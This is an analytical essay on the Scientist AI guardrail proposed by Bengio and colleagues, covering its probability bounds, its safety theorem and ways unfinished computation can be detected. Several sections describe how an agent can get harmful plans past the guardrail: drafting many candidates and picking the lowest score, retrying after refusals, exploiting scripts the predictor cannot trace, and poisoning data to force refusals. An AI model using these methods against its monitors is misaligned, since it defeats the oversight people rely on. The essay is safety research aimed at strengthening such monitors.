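Bengio and colleagues do not assume that the Predictor will work out everything its data imply. They rely on a property called epistemic caution to control the gap. Definition 4.2 uses a number ρ between 0 and 1 and counts an estimate Q as a failure in two cases, where Pₙ is the target:

Q < ρ/2 while Pₙ > ρ, or Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, an estimate below 5% is a failure if the target is above 10%, and an estimate above 95% is a failure if the target is below 90%. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if these failures become vanishingly rare as training continues.

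The failure rate shows false confidence that a calibration score can miss. The predictor that skimmed 1,000 scripts gave 20 harmful scripts a 1% probability of harm and 10 safe ones a 99% probability. With ρ = 0.1, all 30 count as failures, so its failure rate is 3%.

A predictor that hedges by answering 50% to every question never fails at any value of ρ, because 50% is never within ρ/2 of 0 or 1. With ρ = 0.1, the 5% estimate for the untraced script doesn't count as a failure either, because it is not below 5%. This holds even if the script deletes the backups and the target is 100%. An estimate of 6% with a target of 100% isn't a failure either, and a guardrail with C at 10% would then approve an action that is certain to cause harm.

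With a larger ρ, the 6% estimate would count as confident. At ρ = 0.2, for example, any estimate below 10% does. The full definition is much more demanding because it requires failures to become rare for every ρ between 0 and 1, but a predictor that always estimates 50% still counts as cautious under it. Under the relative rule, that predictor is useless as a guardrail because it gives a rise of 0 for every output and so releases all of them.

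Low probabilities cause a further problem, because epistemic caution measures gaps in probability while the guardrail measures differences in log-odds. Suppose the Predictor gives a harm probability of 0.1% for both release and abstention, and the targets are 9.9% for release and 0.1% for abstention. With ρ = 0.1, this doesn't count as a failure, because the release target is not above 10%. But the guardrail calculates a log-odds rise of 0 when the exact rise is 4.7. To rule this out, ρ would have to be about as small as the harm probability for abstention, and different for each context.

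Proposition 4.14 states that the Predictor will become epistemically cautious for small values of ρ. The Predictor fails to be cautious only when its estimate differs from the target by more than ρ/2, and the paper assumes that training eventually makes gaps of any fixed size rare among the questions that arise in use. Because the proposition derives caution from the assumption that the estimates converge, it is not separate evidence that the Predictor will handle hard calculations. It also does not show how much computation convergence takes, or whether the Predictor will be cautious on any particular unusual question.

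### How large should the margin be?

The other protection is a margin for error. Claim 4.18 supposes that the estimate lies within δ of the target with probability greater than 1 − β, where β is small. If the estimate then falls inside an interval by more than δ at each end, the target probably lies in the interval as well. For a guardrail with a fixed cut-off, this means approving an action only if

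Q < C − δ.

With C at 10% and δ at 2 percentage points, the guardrail approves actions whose estimated probability of harm is below 8%. If δ is as large as C, it approves nothing, because no probability is below zero. With C at 1%, the predictor's error must therefore be less than one percentage point for the guardrail to approve anything, and considerably less for it to approve much.

When the errors come from hedges, a margin that holds "with probability greater than 1 − β" can still fail for every harmful script. Suppose 30 of 1,000 scripts delete the backups and the predictor returns 3% for each of the 1,000. The estimate is 3 points too high for the 970 safe scripts and 97 points too low for the 30 harmful ones, so a margin of 3 points is correct for 97% of scripts. With C at 10%, the guardrail approves everything below 7%, which includes all 1,000 scripts. The 3% that the margin does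 not cover are the harmful scripts. Covering them would require a margin of 97 points, and the guardrail would then never approve anything.

Margins are even harder to apply to the relative rule, because both estimates can be wrong. Suppose both are 1% and each may be off by half a percentage point. In the worst case, the harm probability is 1.5% on release and 0.5% on abstention, so the rise is 1.1. With k = 1, a guardrail that allowed for this error would withhold the output even though the two estimates are equal. If the possible error is as large as the abstention estimate, the lowest possible risk of abstaining is 0 and the largest possible rise is infinite, so the guardrail would withhold everything at any k. For rare harms, even a tiny error in the probability is enough to cause this.

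An operator also needs a value for δ. Bengio and colleagues say that computing power controls this value, but they do not show how to measure it. Calculating the error directly requires the target posterior, which the Predictor lacks the computation to find. They point out that the Predictor could also answer questions about the posterior, although limited computation makes those answers uncertain too.

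### What the safety theorem covers

The main theorem addresses a different risk, that training might produce a predictor which works towards harmful ends. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, compared with always abstaining, by more than a limit set by the designers. It then sorts predictors into bands with similar training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The theorem says that, at every step of training,

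probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. The proof sums over the bands, so the result depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but neither can be computed directly in practice.

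The paper's case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each, so the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 turns. If one predictor in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence.

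The paper's case for a small C_bad is that training penalises the Predictor for bad predictions but never rewards it for what happens after it answers. Training therefore does not directly favour a predictor with a hidden plan.

Both arguments are more convincing for hidden plans than for missing computation. A predictor that cannot work out how months of flattery affect a vulnerable person will misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason, without any coordination between the errors. This predictor still meets the theorem's definition of dangerous, which depends on the harm and not its cause. But predictors with this weakness may be common among those with similar loss. If so, R_shell is large and the bound guarantees little.

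An appendix to the paper accepts a version of this point, saying that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if the errors that matter for harm hardly change the loss. Failing to trace rare, distant effects could be such an error, because few training questions depend on them. Training may also reduce the loss on easy calculations first, leaving many predictors with a middling loss and the same hard calculations unfinished.

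The same appendix suggests starting training with estimates near 50%, because a dangerous mistake requires a very low estimate of harm. That reasoning holds for a guardrail with a fixed cut-off. Under the relative rule, if both estimates are near 50%, the rise is near 0 and the guardrail releases the output. An untrained predictor is unlikely to do much damage with its own answers, which are all close to 50%, but if it were guarding a capable agent, it would approve nearly everything the agent proposed.

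### Errors without hidden goals

Bengio and colleagues state much of this limitation themselves. They restrict the safety argument to harms that need either many deviations from the posterior or very large ones, and list corrections for finite data and finite computation as outside its scope. LawZero says in its release that the argument does not cover "one-off honest mistakes", deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. A guardrail that approves the wrong script because nobody traced it has made such a mistake. The paper also leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

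Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable. They reply that approximation errors may call for conservatism but "do not, by themselves, reintroduce a reward signal for steering the world". In Appendix C.2 of the paper, they add that operators can control missed harms with the threshold and a margin, and that the system should abstain in safety-critical cases when uncertainty is large.

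This is a reasonable answer about hidden goals. A predictor that returns 5% because it has not traced a script does not want the backups deleted, and giving it less computing power does not create a motive. Even many such errors would not be deception, and developers could hope to reduce them by adding computation. The cancelling-hedges example is not evidence against the claim that training for accuracy discourages scheming.

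But a guardrail also has to make the right decision about the action it is evaluating, whatever the reason for a wrong estimate. Here the reply depends on the operator knowing when the uncertainty is large. In the folder example, the two estimates are both an unremarkable 5%, so the operator gets no warning from comparing them. Lowering k from 1 to 0.1 would make no difference. Abstaining whenever an estimate is far from 0 and 1 would catch some hedges, but it would also block restarts in storms, where there may be nothing left to compute.

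Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to do the missing computation by running code, searching databases or calling a simulator, provided that this reduces the approximation error on the current question and that the result enters the Predictor only as information. For the script, a run on a copy of the machine could replace the 5% with an answer near 0 or 100% on the release side. They leave the design of such a system to later work, and someone would still have to decide which questions deserve the extra computation.

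The paper lists among its future directions a separate estimator of the error in the guardrail's risk figure, which would let the threshold become stricter when the error is likely to be large. For the relative rule, this estimator would have to estimate the error in the difference between the two estimates. It would also have to allow for a rise of 0 occurring either because the output is harmless or because the Predictor has not computed what the output does.

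## Can an adversary steer the guardrail towards questions it computes badly?

An adversary can exploit the guardrail's unfinished computation. Someone who has traced the scripts can submit only the harmful ones, and the guardrail will still score each of them at 5%. Chance doesn't give an adversary this opening, because nobody can choose how a storm at the old site turns out.

How much an adversary gains depends on how freely they can choose questions. If they can make any one question at most M times as common as in ordinary use, the share of questions that the predictor gets badly wrong can rise by at most a factor of M. For example, submitting only the 50 harmful scripts out of 1,000 makes each of them 20 times as common, which raises the harm rate from 5% to 100%. If a predictor goes badly wrong on one question in a million, an adversary with M = 1,000 can raise that to one in 1,000.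 An adversary who can ask anything and knows where the errors are can raise it to 100%.

### A guarantee about ordinary use

Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that false confidence becomes vanishingly rare as the Predictor trains. They add that this guarantee "is distributional", meaning that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual questions. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions.

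The formal assumption behind the guarantee concerns the questions that arise after training, which could include an adversary's, but it uses the same distribution of questions at every stage of training. An agent that studies the current Predictor and asks about its mistakes produces a different distribution for each version. Suppose further training keeps halving the Predictor's error rate in ordinary use, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%. If the agent can still find one mistake in each version and keep asking about it, the error rate on the agent's questions stays at 100%. The paper puts adversarial queries outside its scope.

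It does require training to give at least a fixed share of its weight to questions about harm, which matters because a predictor is likely to be weakest where it has been trained least. But the requirement still concerns an average over harm questions, and an adversary needs only one that the predictor computes badly.

Steering also weakens the paper's argument that dangerous predictors are rare. The paper's figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the mental-health chatbot assumes one reply for each of the 10,000 critical turns. If the chatbot instead drafts 2,000 harmful replies per turn, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing the guardrail by mistake, it has about a 99.998% chance of finding a reply it can send on every turn. The Predictor's errors don't have to be coordinated, because the chatbot can choose the drafts that the guardrail wrongly passes.

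The paper's theorem still holds in this case, but R_shell is no longer small if most predictors with similar training loss have errors that an agent can find.

### How selection happens without malice

An agent may select for the guardrail's errors without intending to deceive it. If the agent drafts many plans and keeps the one with the lowest harm score, it favours plans whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

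Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the general problem with ranking options by estimated value. Even if each estimate is right on average, the top-ranked option tends to turn out worse than estimated, because an overestimate makes an option more likely to rank first. In their example of three equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average.

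The effect is smaller when the options really differ, but it can still be large. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the paper revised the figures for this case because of an error in the simulation. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first published. When they differ by three standard deviations, it falls to 0.07, and the procedure picks the best option 98% of the time.

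More options make the problem worse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a bias of about two standard deviations for 30 options, and the same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100. With a guardrail, the agent looks for the lowest score, so the bias is downward. Suppose every plan carries a 20% risk, and the guardrail's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. If the threshold C is 10%, the guardrail should block every plan.

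| Plans drafted | Average error of the lowest score | Typical lowest score | Chance that it passes C = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations too low | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 2.0 standard deviations too low | 8% | 80% |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations too low | 7% | 99.5% |

A guardrail that stops 95% of these plans one at a time will almost always pass the best-looking of 100.

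Scores that add up over several steps have the same problem. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) considers candidates with equal average scores and shows that the expected highest total is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each step. By symmetry, if errors in the harm scores add up over the steps of a long plan and an agent picks the plan with the lowest total, each further step leaves the expected bias the same or makes it worse.

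Choosing plans with low scores is still often a good idea. If the true risks vary as much as the errors do, about half of the apparent improvement in log-odds is real. Suppose the plans' log-odds of harm vary around the 20% level with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the errors. The lowest of 100 scores is then typically about 4%, and that plan's true risk is about 9%, which is lower than average but more than twice what the guardrail reports.

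### What calibration can prevent

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as evidence and combining it with prior knowledge about similar options. In the last example, this moves the score halfway back towards the average in log-odds, from 4% to 9%. If all the plans carry the same risk, the correction moves every score back to 20%, and the agent no longer gains anything by choosing among them.

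The target posterior needs no such correction because it already averages over everything the data leave open. Choosing the plan with the lowest target probability therefore does not make that probability too low. Smith and Winkler similarly define an option's true value as the value that an analysis with unlimited resources, including computing power, would find.

A well-calibrated predictor provides some of this protection without finishing its computation. Suppose 3% of the plans scored 3% turn out to be harmful. If an agent draws its plans from the same population and selects only by score, it will cause harm 3% of the time when it picks one of these plans. The hedge of 5% for every script is an extreme case, because all the scores are equal and an agent looking for the lowest one chooses at random.

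Agents choose plans for their usefulness, which can be related to harm in ways the predictor has not worked out. Suppose an agent drafts 20 scripts to free disk space, each with an independent 5% chance of deleting the backups. Deleting the backups frees more space than anything else the scripts do. The predictor scores every script at 5%, so all 20 pass a 10% cut-off, and the agent runs the one it expects to free the most space. The probability that this script deletes the backups is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agent is not trying to destroy the backups, and the predictor was calibrated on the scripts before the agent chose among them.

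The guardrail could use the agent's choice as evidence. If the context records that the agent chose this script from 20 drafts because it frees the most space, a predictor that still can't trace scripts could learn to return a 64% probability of harm, and the guardrail would refuse the script. The 2026 design allows the context to include a history of past queries, but the agent may have discarded the other 19 drafts without submitting them to the guardrail.

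Training can build this kind of selection into the agent. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". Suppose developers train an agent with the guardrail in place and reward it for completed tasks. A plan that takes a dangerous shortcut earns the full reward if it passes the guardrail and nothing if it is blocked, so training makes plans like the ones that passed more common. This can happen even if the agent has no representation of the guardrail. The Scientist AI design excludes such rewards from the Predictor's training, but it doesn't control how other developers train the agents it checks.

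### Making harmless actions look dangerous

An adversary may also want the guardrail to block useful work, such as a security update or a rival's project. Hedges make this easier too, because when the predictor cannot distinguish a harmless action from harmful ones, it gives them all the same average score.

Suppose the predictor learns the usual harm rate for a type of script from 1,000 past cases, 50 of them harmful. Someone then runs 56 more harmful scripts of that type on their own machines and gets the true results into the predictor's data. The rate rises to 106 in 1,056, just over 10%, so a guardrail with C at 10% now blocks every script of the type, including the safe ones. A predictor that traced each script would still let the safe ones through.

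The 2026 paper requires that nobody select the training data adversarially, and it leaves such attacks outside its analysis. Bengio and colleagues believe that selecting data to cause a particular effect would be difficult. That seems reasonable for broad questions with a lot of evidence, but there may be only a few records about an obscure type of script.

An adversary can more easily make a guardrail block an action if it uses a worst-case check rather than an average. In the folder example, misleading evidence that raised theory D's weight from 2% to just over 5% would bring it into the plausible set. The worst-case bound would jump from 2% to 60%, while the weighted average would rise only to about 4%.

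Needless refusals can also lead to harmful approvals later. An operator whose guardrail blocks most safe scripts may raise the cut-off to get work done, and harmful scripts that score the same as the safe ones will then pass too.

### Do hard questions have to exist?

Results in complexity theory make it unlikely that a developer could remove these openings by training a predictor that answers every question accurately and quickly. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with a probability for each one given its direct causes. "NP-hard" means a fast method for every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

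Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below one half is also NP-hard in general.

Even a rough estimate of the probability of harm can be hard to compute. Suppose a machine has 100 hidden switches, each equally likely to be on or off. Its alarm sounds if the switches satisfy a long list of conditions, which is dangerous, or if a harmless fault occurs, which has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The alarm has sounded. If at least one setting of the switches satisfies the list, the probability of danger is almost 1, because each setting has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, far greater than the fault's. If no setting satisfies the list, the fault must have caused the alarm, and the probability of danger is 0. Even an estimate that is off by 40 percentage points would therefore show whether any of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings satisfies the list, and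 finding that out for arbitrary lists is a classic NP-hard problem.

Simulation does not help here, because almost no simulated run sets off the alarm. When the alarm isn't used as evidence, simulation works well, and 10,000 runs estimate the probability of any event in the network with a typical error of at most half a percentage point. The difficulty comes from explaining an observation that was very unlikely in advance.

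These theorems don't give an adversary much direct help. If the common belief is right, they imply that any fast method fails on some questions, but the failures may be rare or unrelated to harm. To benefit from a hard question, the adversary also has to know the answer, since otherwise they are no better than the guardrail at telling harmful actions from safe ones. The guardrail's fallback estimate must also be below the cut-off, or the action will not pass.

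Some hard questions are easy to create together with their answers. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from a large enough product in a practical time. Cryptography relies on problems like this, and NP-hardness alone does not guarantee that they exist. This matters for a guardrail because an agent that writes a program may know what the program does without having to work it out from the text.

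Most openings for an adversary are probably simpler. Tracing a script that runs for ten minutes takes roughly ten minutes on a similar machine if its inputs are known. That is not hard in Cooper's sense, but a guardrail with one second to decide cannot do it. Judging only one specific action normally makes a run-time guardrail's task easier, but this helps less when an adversary picks the action.

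### A guardrail as capable as the agent

Bengio addresses the capability gap by saying that a safeguard must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, LawZero planned at its launch to start with open-source models and scale up through partnerships with governments or other research institutions. If agents improve faster than LawZero can scale up, the guardrail will be weaker than the agents it monitors.

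A guardrail as capable as the agent may not be enough, because the agent can spend hours looking for one harmful plan that the guardrail misjudges, while the guardrail has to check every action on time. Suppose the guardrail misjudges one harmful plan in a million, and the agent can recognise such a plan when it finds one. At one plan per second, the search takes about 12 days on average. A thousand copies of the agent would need about 17 minutes. If the guardrail made a tenth as many errors, the search would take only ten times as long.

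The guardrail has advantages too. It only has to judge a plan, which is often easier than inventing one, and it can reject the plan without finding out exactly what would go wrong. It may also have access to records the agent cannot see. Whether these advantages outweigh the agent's freedom to choose the question probably depends on the type of action, because checking a short script is much easier than checking the first step of a plan that takes months.

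### Limits on repeated attempts

An agent that learns from refusals can search by trial and error. If the agent proposes another action after each refusal, normal operation already selects somewhat for actions that pass.

Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, and every plan that completes the agent's task is harmful. Over 300 independent attempts, the agent has about a 95% chance of getting at least one approval. Limiting it to five attempts reduces that chance to about 5%. In the chatbot example, allowing ten drafts per turn instead of 2,000 would lower the chance of finding a usable reply to about 10% per turn, and success on all 10,000 turns would again be practically impossible.

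Repeating the same question can also help an agent if the estimate involves random sampling. Suppose an action's true risk is 12%, C is 10%, and the predictor uses 100 new simulated outcomes each time. The action passes about a third of the time, so five submissions give it roughly an 87% chance of passing at least once. Storing the first answer and reusing it for repeat submissions would prevent this.

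These limits have to sit outside the Predictor, which in the 2026 design is stateless and so keeps no memory of earlier questions. Bengio and colleagues see this as protection against strategies that need a lasting memory, but it also means the Predictor cannot recognise the 300th version of a plan unless the Scaffold includes the earlier ones in the context. A limit also has to count similar plans together, across all copies of the agent. It cannot stop someone who traces the scripts privately and submits a harmful one on the first attempt.

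### Blocking by default

A guardrail could refuse every action whose consequences it has not worked out. This would stop the harmful scripts that pass with a hedged harm probability of 5%, provided that the guardrail can detect when its computation is unfinished. But anyone who can make an action's effects slow to compute could then block that action. An adversary could use this to delay a security update.

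The 2026 paper's comparison with abstention assumes that withholding an output is the conservative choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is risky need separate analysis, and that a guardrail for agents needs a conservative default action. For the overheating server, that default might be a shutdown procedure that engineers have checked in advance. An adversary could then force a shutdown but not keep the server running until it was damaged.

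### Structural defences

Bengio and colleagues argue in the final section of their 2026 paper that the design should be partly robust to adversarial queries, prompt injection and data poisoning. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Because the training data separate claims from facts, the Predictor should treat such an instruction as a fact about the document, not a command. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading records in the training data. The same separation should keep the Predictor from simply accepting a planted claim as true. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out attacks on the training data as a whole or on the software that labels the sources.

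These defences protect against commands and false claims, but a harmful script may contain neither. The Predictor can receive an accurate copy of the script and the identity of its author, ignore any instructions in the comments, and still return a 5% probability of harm because it has not traced what the script does. The labelling would also fail to stop the 56 extra harmful scripts, since their records are true.

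The paper's proposed estimator of the guardrail's own error is more directly relevant. But an agent searching for plans that the guardrail will approve would also select plans on which this second estimator fails. The search would take ten times as long if the second estimator missed one in ten of the Predictor's mistakes, independently of everything else, but hardly any longer if it and the Predictor overlooked the same difficult calculations.

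### What researchers have tested

In the exploding-machine trial from the 2024 paper, the agent tends to choose options with high expected rewards, which draws it towards explosions even though it isn't looking for them. This is a mild form of selection. But the agent does not search for mistakes in the guardrail, and the calculations are exact, so there are no approximation errors to find.

The researchers measured the reliability of the worst-case bound with an agent that acted at random. At large α, the bound was usually too low for the most dangerous actions, so it would have failed more often for an agent that preferred those actions.

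The 2026 paper proposes tests for the Scientist AI guardrail but reports no results. One is an adversarial search for dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. This search compares different predictors, whereas a test of steering would keep one predictor fixed and vary the questions.

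Researchers could run a simple version of this test in the exploding-machine game, using a guardrail that evaluates only some of the possible lists and an agent that chooses among 1, 10 or 100 candidate actions. They could compare the harm rate among approved actions for three agents: one that chooses at random, one that picks the action with the lowest score and one that picks the action with the highest expected reward. Running the same agents against the exact guardrail would show how much of any increase in the harm rate comes from the missing computation.

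## Can unfinished computation be told apart from genuine uncertainty?

If a guardrail could detect when its calculations were unfinished, it could continue calculating for the script and stop for the storm. The harm probability alone can't distinguish the two cases, because it is 5% for both actions. The variance can't either, because for a yes-or-no event it is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 whenever p is 5%.

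The predictor therefore needs at least one more number. Let r be the rate at which harm would occur if someone repeated the same action under the same conditions. At the old site, r is 5% per storm. For the script, r is either 0 or 100%. The variance then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of r(1 − r) + variance of r.

The average of r(1 − r) measures chance, and the variance of r measures doubt about a fixed fact. All of the 0.0475 is chance for the storm and doubt about a fixed fact for the script. But even this split does not separate missing data from missing computation. For the untested battery from a batch in which 5% are defective, all of the 0.0475 is also doubt about a fixed fact, and reasoning alone cannot show whether that battery works.

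The split is also hard to estimate. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 result by Barber that if each case in the training data comes with only one outcome, nobody can in general work out how close a model's probabilities are to the true ones without making assumptions about the process that produces the outcomes.

### An exact split in Gaussian processes

Researchers can write down the computational part of the uncertainty exactly in a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of an unknown quantity that varies over space or time, such as temperature across a region. Given readings at some points, the model returns an estimate and a variance for every other point. The exact calculation requires solving n equations for n readings, and the work grows with the cube of n, so doubling the readings multiplies it by about eight. Large problems therefore need approximations.

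Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, treat the unsolved part of these equations as something to be uncertain about. Write v for the prior variance at the point of interest, c for the list of covariances between that point and the readings, and K for the table of covariances among the readings, including noise. After i steps, the solver has an approximation Mᵢ to the inverse of K. The variance is then

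(v − cᵀK⁻¹c) + cᵀ(K⁻¹ − Mᵢ)c = v − cᵀMᵢc.

The part in the first brackets is the exact posterior variance, which would remain after unlimited computation. The other part on the left is the computational uncertainty, which shrinks as Mᵢ approaches K⁻¹ and reaches zero after at most n steps if no step repeats earlier work.

Suppose a quantity has a prior variance of 1, and nine instruments have each measured it with a noise variance of 1. If the solver uses one reading per step, its remaining variance after j readings is 1 ÷ (1 + j).

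| Readings used, out of nine | Total variance | Exact posterior variance | Computational part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Only the total is easy to compute, because K⁻¹ cancels out of it. In a large problem, finding either part separately would take the calculation the method is meant to avoid. An operator who sees a total of 0.2 knows how much to trust the estimate, but not whether the model has used four of nine available readings or had only four and used them all.

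Wenger and colleagues also prove that the total variance is the right size for the worst case. Among all functions up to a certain complexity under the prior, the estimate's largest possible error equals the square root of the sum of the total variance and the noise variance. The largest possible gap between the approximate and exact estimates equals the square root of the computational part of the variance.

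On benchmark datasets with 5,287 to 57,247 training points, the method predicted more accurately every time than a popular fast approximation that summarises the data at a few chosen points, though it took longer when both used the same points. It needed about half the computation of a standard iterative solver to predict equally well.

Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, made the method fast enough to train on 1.8 million data points in a few hours on a single graphics processor. For fixed model settings, the variance is never smaller than the exact one, and it never rises as the solver does more work. This guarantee does not cover errors in choosing the settings. The paper also shows the fast approximation going wrong in a region with little data. Its estimate of uncertainty about the underlying function was almost zero, and it classified nearly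 all the remaining variation as measurement noise, including the effects of its own shortcuts.

The computation-aware method can also be much too cautious. Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2024) point out in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* that the most common version chooses its steps using the solution being sought, but updates its uncertainty as if the steps did not depend on that solution. Its estimates are therefore usually much closer to the exact answer than its variance suggests. Hegde and colleagues prove that a calibrated solver gives a calibrated result, and propose a version that works best with few steps and few points to predict.

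*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes differential equation solvers that report uncertainty about their own numerical error. A program can use this uncertainty to decide where to compute more finely. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) applies the same idea to recordings of brain activity. In tests on simulated data, approximate methods gave less meaningful uncertainty estimates when they ignored computational uncertainty. On small real datasets, the method offered little benefit to users who did not want uncertainty estimates.

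All of this depends on each step of the solver being a simple measurement of a quantity with a known bell-shaped distribution, which lets the model calculate how much remains unknown. A predictor that has read 40 lines of a script has no comparable formula for what the remaining lines might do.

### Questions about the target posterior

A more general approach is to ask the predictor about its own target, for example how likely it is that "the target posterior probability of harm is below 10%". The prior and the data settle whether this statement is true, so an exact reasoner would give it a probability of 0 or 1. Bengio and colleagues (2026) conclude that any probability in between reflects limited computation. The only exception is a target of exactly 10%.

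A well-trained predictor should give this statement a probability close to 100% for the storm at the old site. It should also do so for the untested battery, because more reasoning about the same data would not change the 5% estimate. For the script, it should give 95%, since the target is 0 for 95% of such scripts and 100% for the rest. This question therefore separates the battery from the script, which the distinction between chance and fixed facts does not do.

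The new site is a less extreme case. Before the predictor uses the log of eight storms, its harm estimate is 11%. The target is 5% if the log shows no power cuts and about 15% if it shows one. The predictor initially gives a 51% probability to the log showing no cuts, so it should also give 51% to the target being below 10%. The log in fact shows no cuts, so that probability should rise to 100% once the predictor has read it.

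Repeating the question with other limits would show the predictor's probability distribution over its target. For the storm, the answer should jump from 0 to 100% as the limit passes 5%. For the script, it should be 95% at every limit between 0 and 100%. In each case, the distribution's mean should equal the original estimate. If it doesn't, the predictor has not finished computing its answer to at least one of the questions.

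This test can fail because the same limited predictor answers both questions. If it has not worked out that the text and the machine determine what the script does, it may treat the script like a storm and return nearly 100%. A guardrail would then accept the hedged estimate as a finished answer.

Training could reduce this problem, but only where someone can supply correct answers about the target. Developers could obtain these answers for small problems and for scripts they have traced, but not for a plan with consequences over several years, where it matters most to detect what the guardrail has missed. Bengio and colleagues count such answers among the truths that training enforces, but they assume, as an idealisation, that the observable facts include every possible deduction.

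An uncertain answer does not prove that the computation is unfinished. According to the paper, the Predictor's hidden layers may contain deductions that do not show up in its answers.

### Watching whether the estimate moves

An operator could also give the predictor more computation and see whether its estimates change. The storm estimate should stay at 5% however long the predictor works, while tracing the script completely moves its estimate to 0 or 100%.

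This works well for measuring a whole group. If developers trace a random sample of scripts to the end and square each change in the estimate, the average should be close to 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.0475. That equals the entire variance, so all the doubt about those scripts came from unfinished computation. For storms at the old site, the same calculation would give zero. But the average applies only to the group, and developers can calculate it only if they can finish the traces.

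When a predictor has only partly analyzed a single action, changes in its estimate are a less reliable guide to whether more computation would help. Suppose a script has 400 lines and a harmful command is equally likely to be anywhere in it. If the predictor reads 200 lines and finds nothing, its estimate should fall from 5% to about 2.6%, which shows that reading helps. But if the script spends 399 lines assembling the name of a folder and deletes that folder in line 400, the predictor may learn nothing about the harm until the end. An operator who increased the reading limit from 50 lines to 100 and then to 200 would see 5% each time and might wrongly conclude that the uncertainty was genuine.

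The same thing can happen in a Gaussian process. Wenger and colleagues show that if the steps come in an unlucky order, the solver's estimate stays at zero for n − 1 steps and becomes exact at step n. For example, suppose a quantity has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and two readings, each with a noise variance of 1, both equal 1. The exact estimate is 2/3. If the solver's first step uses only the difference between the readings, which is 0 and carries no information about the quantity, the estimate stays at 0 until the second step brings it to 2/3.

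In this example, the total variance is still 1 after the wasted step, three times the exact value of 1/3, which is a sign that the computation is unfinished. The estimate does not move and gives no such sign, so a predictor that has only an estimate would miss it.

Estimates can also change when there is nothing left to compute, because random sampling makes them vary from run to run. More computation may also make estimates less accurate for a while. Bengio and colleagues note that the Predictor's error rate on deducible statements need not fall steadily before it reaches its limit.

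In the 2025 and 2026 tests of language models, extra reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident about scientific statements and led a classifier that Chegini and colleagues tested to flag a safe text. An operator who relied on changes in the estimate to identify unfinished computation would have mistaken both results for progress.

A stable verdict is ambiguous evidence too. The reasoning guard that Na tested rarely changed its verdict when it reasoned again, probably because its answer was mostly fixed before the reasoning began.

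### Predicting pairs

Johnson and colleagues propose a test in which they train a model on pairs of independent responses to the same question. The model is given one response when it predicts the other, which they call cheating. If the model already has the right probabilities, the first response doesn't change its prediction of the second, so the size of any change measures how much information about those probabilities it lacked.

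Let p be the model's probability of harm, and p′ its probability of harm on a second attempt after it has seen harm on the first. The measure is

V = p × (p′ − p).

If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the variance of r among the cases that the model cannot tell apart.

Suppose a script runs on two identical copies of a machine. If the first run deletes the backups, the second will too, so p′ is 100% and V is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The probability of harm on both machines is 5%. For two independent storms at the old site, p′ is still 5% and V is zero. The probability of harm in both storms is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

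The new site lies in between. After one power cut, the fragile-grid theory becomes more likely and the risk for the next storm rises from 5% to about 14%, which makes V about 0.0045. Johnson and colleagues prove that r lies within √(V ÷ β) of the model's estimate with probability at least 1 − β. With β at 5%, that margin is about 30 percentage points, which is loose because the risk is only 20% even under the fragile-grid theory.

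At run time, the guardrail would not need a real second attempt, because the model can score both probabilities itself. The pairs are needed only for training and checking. For yes-or-no outcomes, a separate set of real pairs can also correct a badly calibrated model's margins without any assumptions about the process. Like other calibration results, this correction holds on average over the kind of questions in the set, not for each question.

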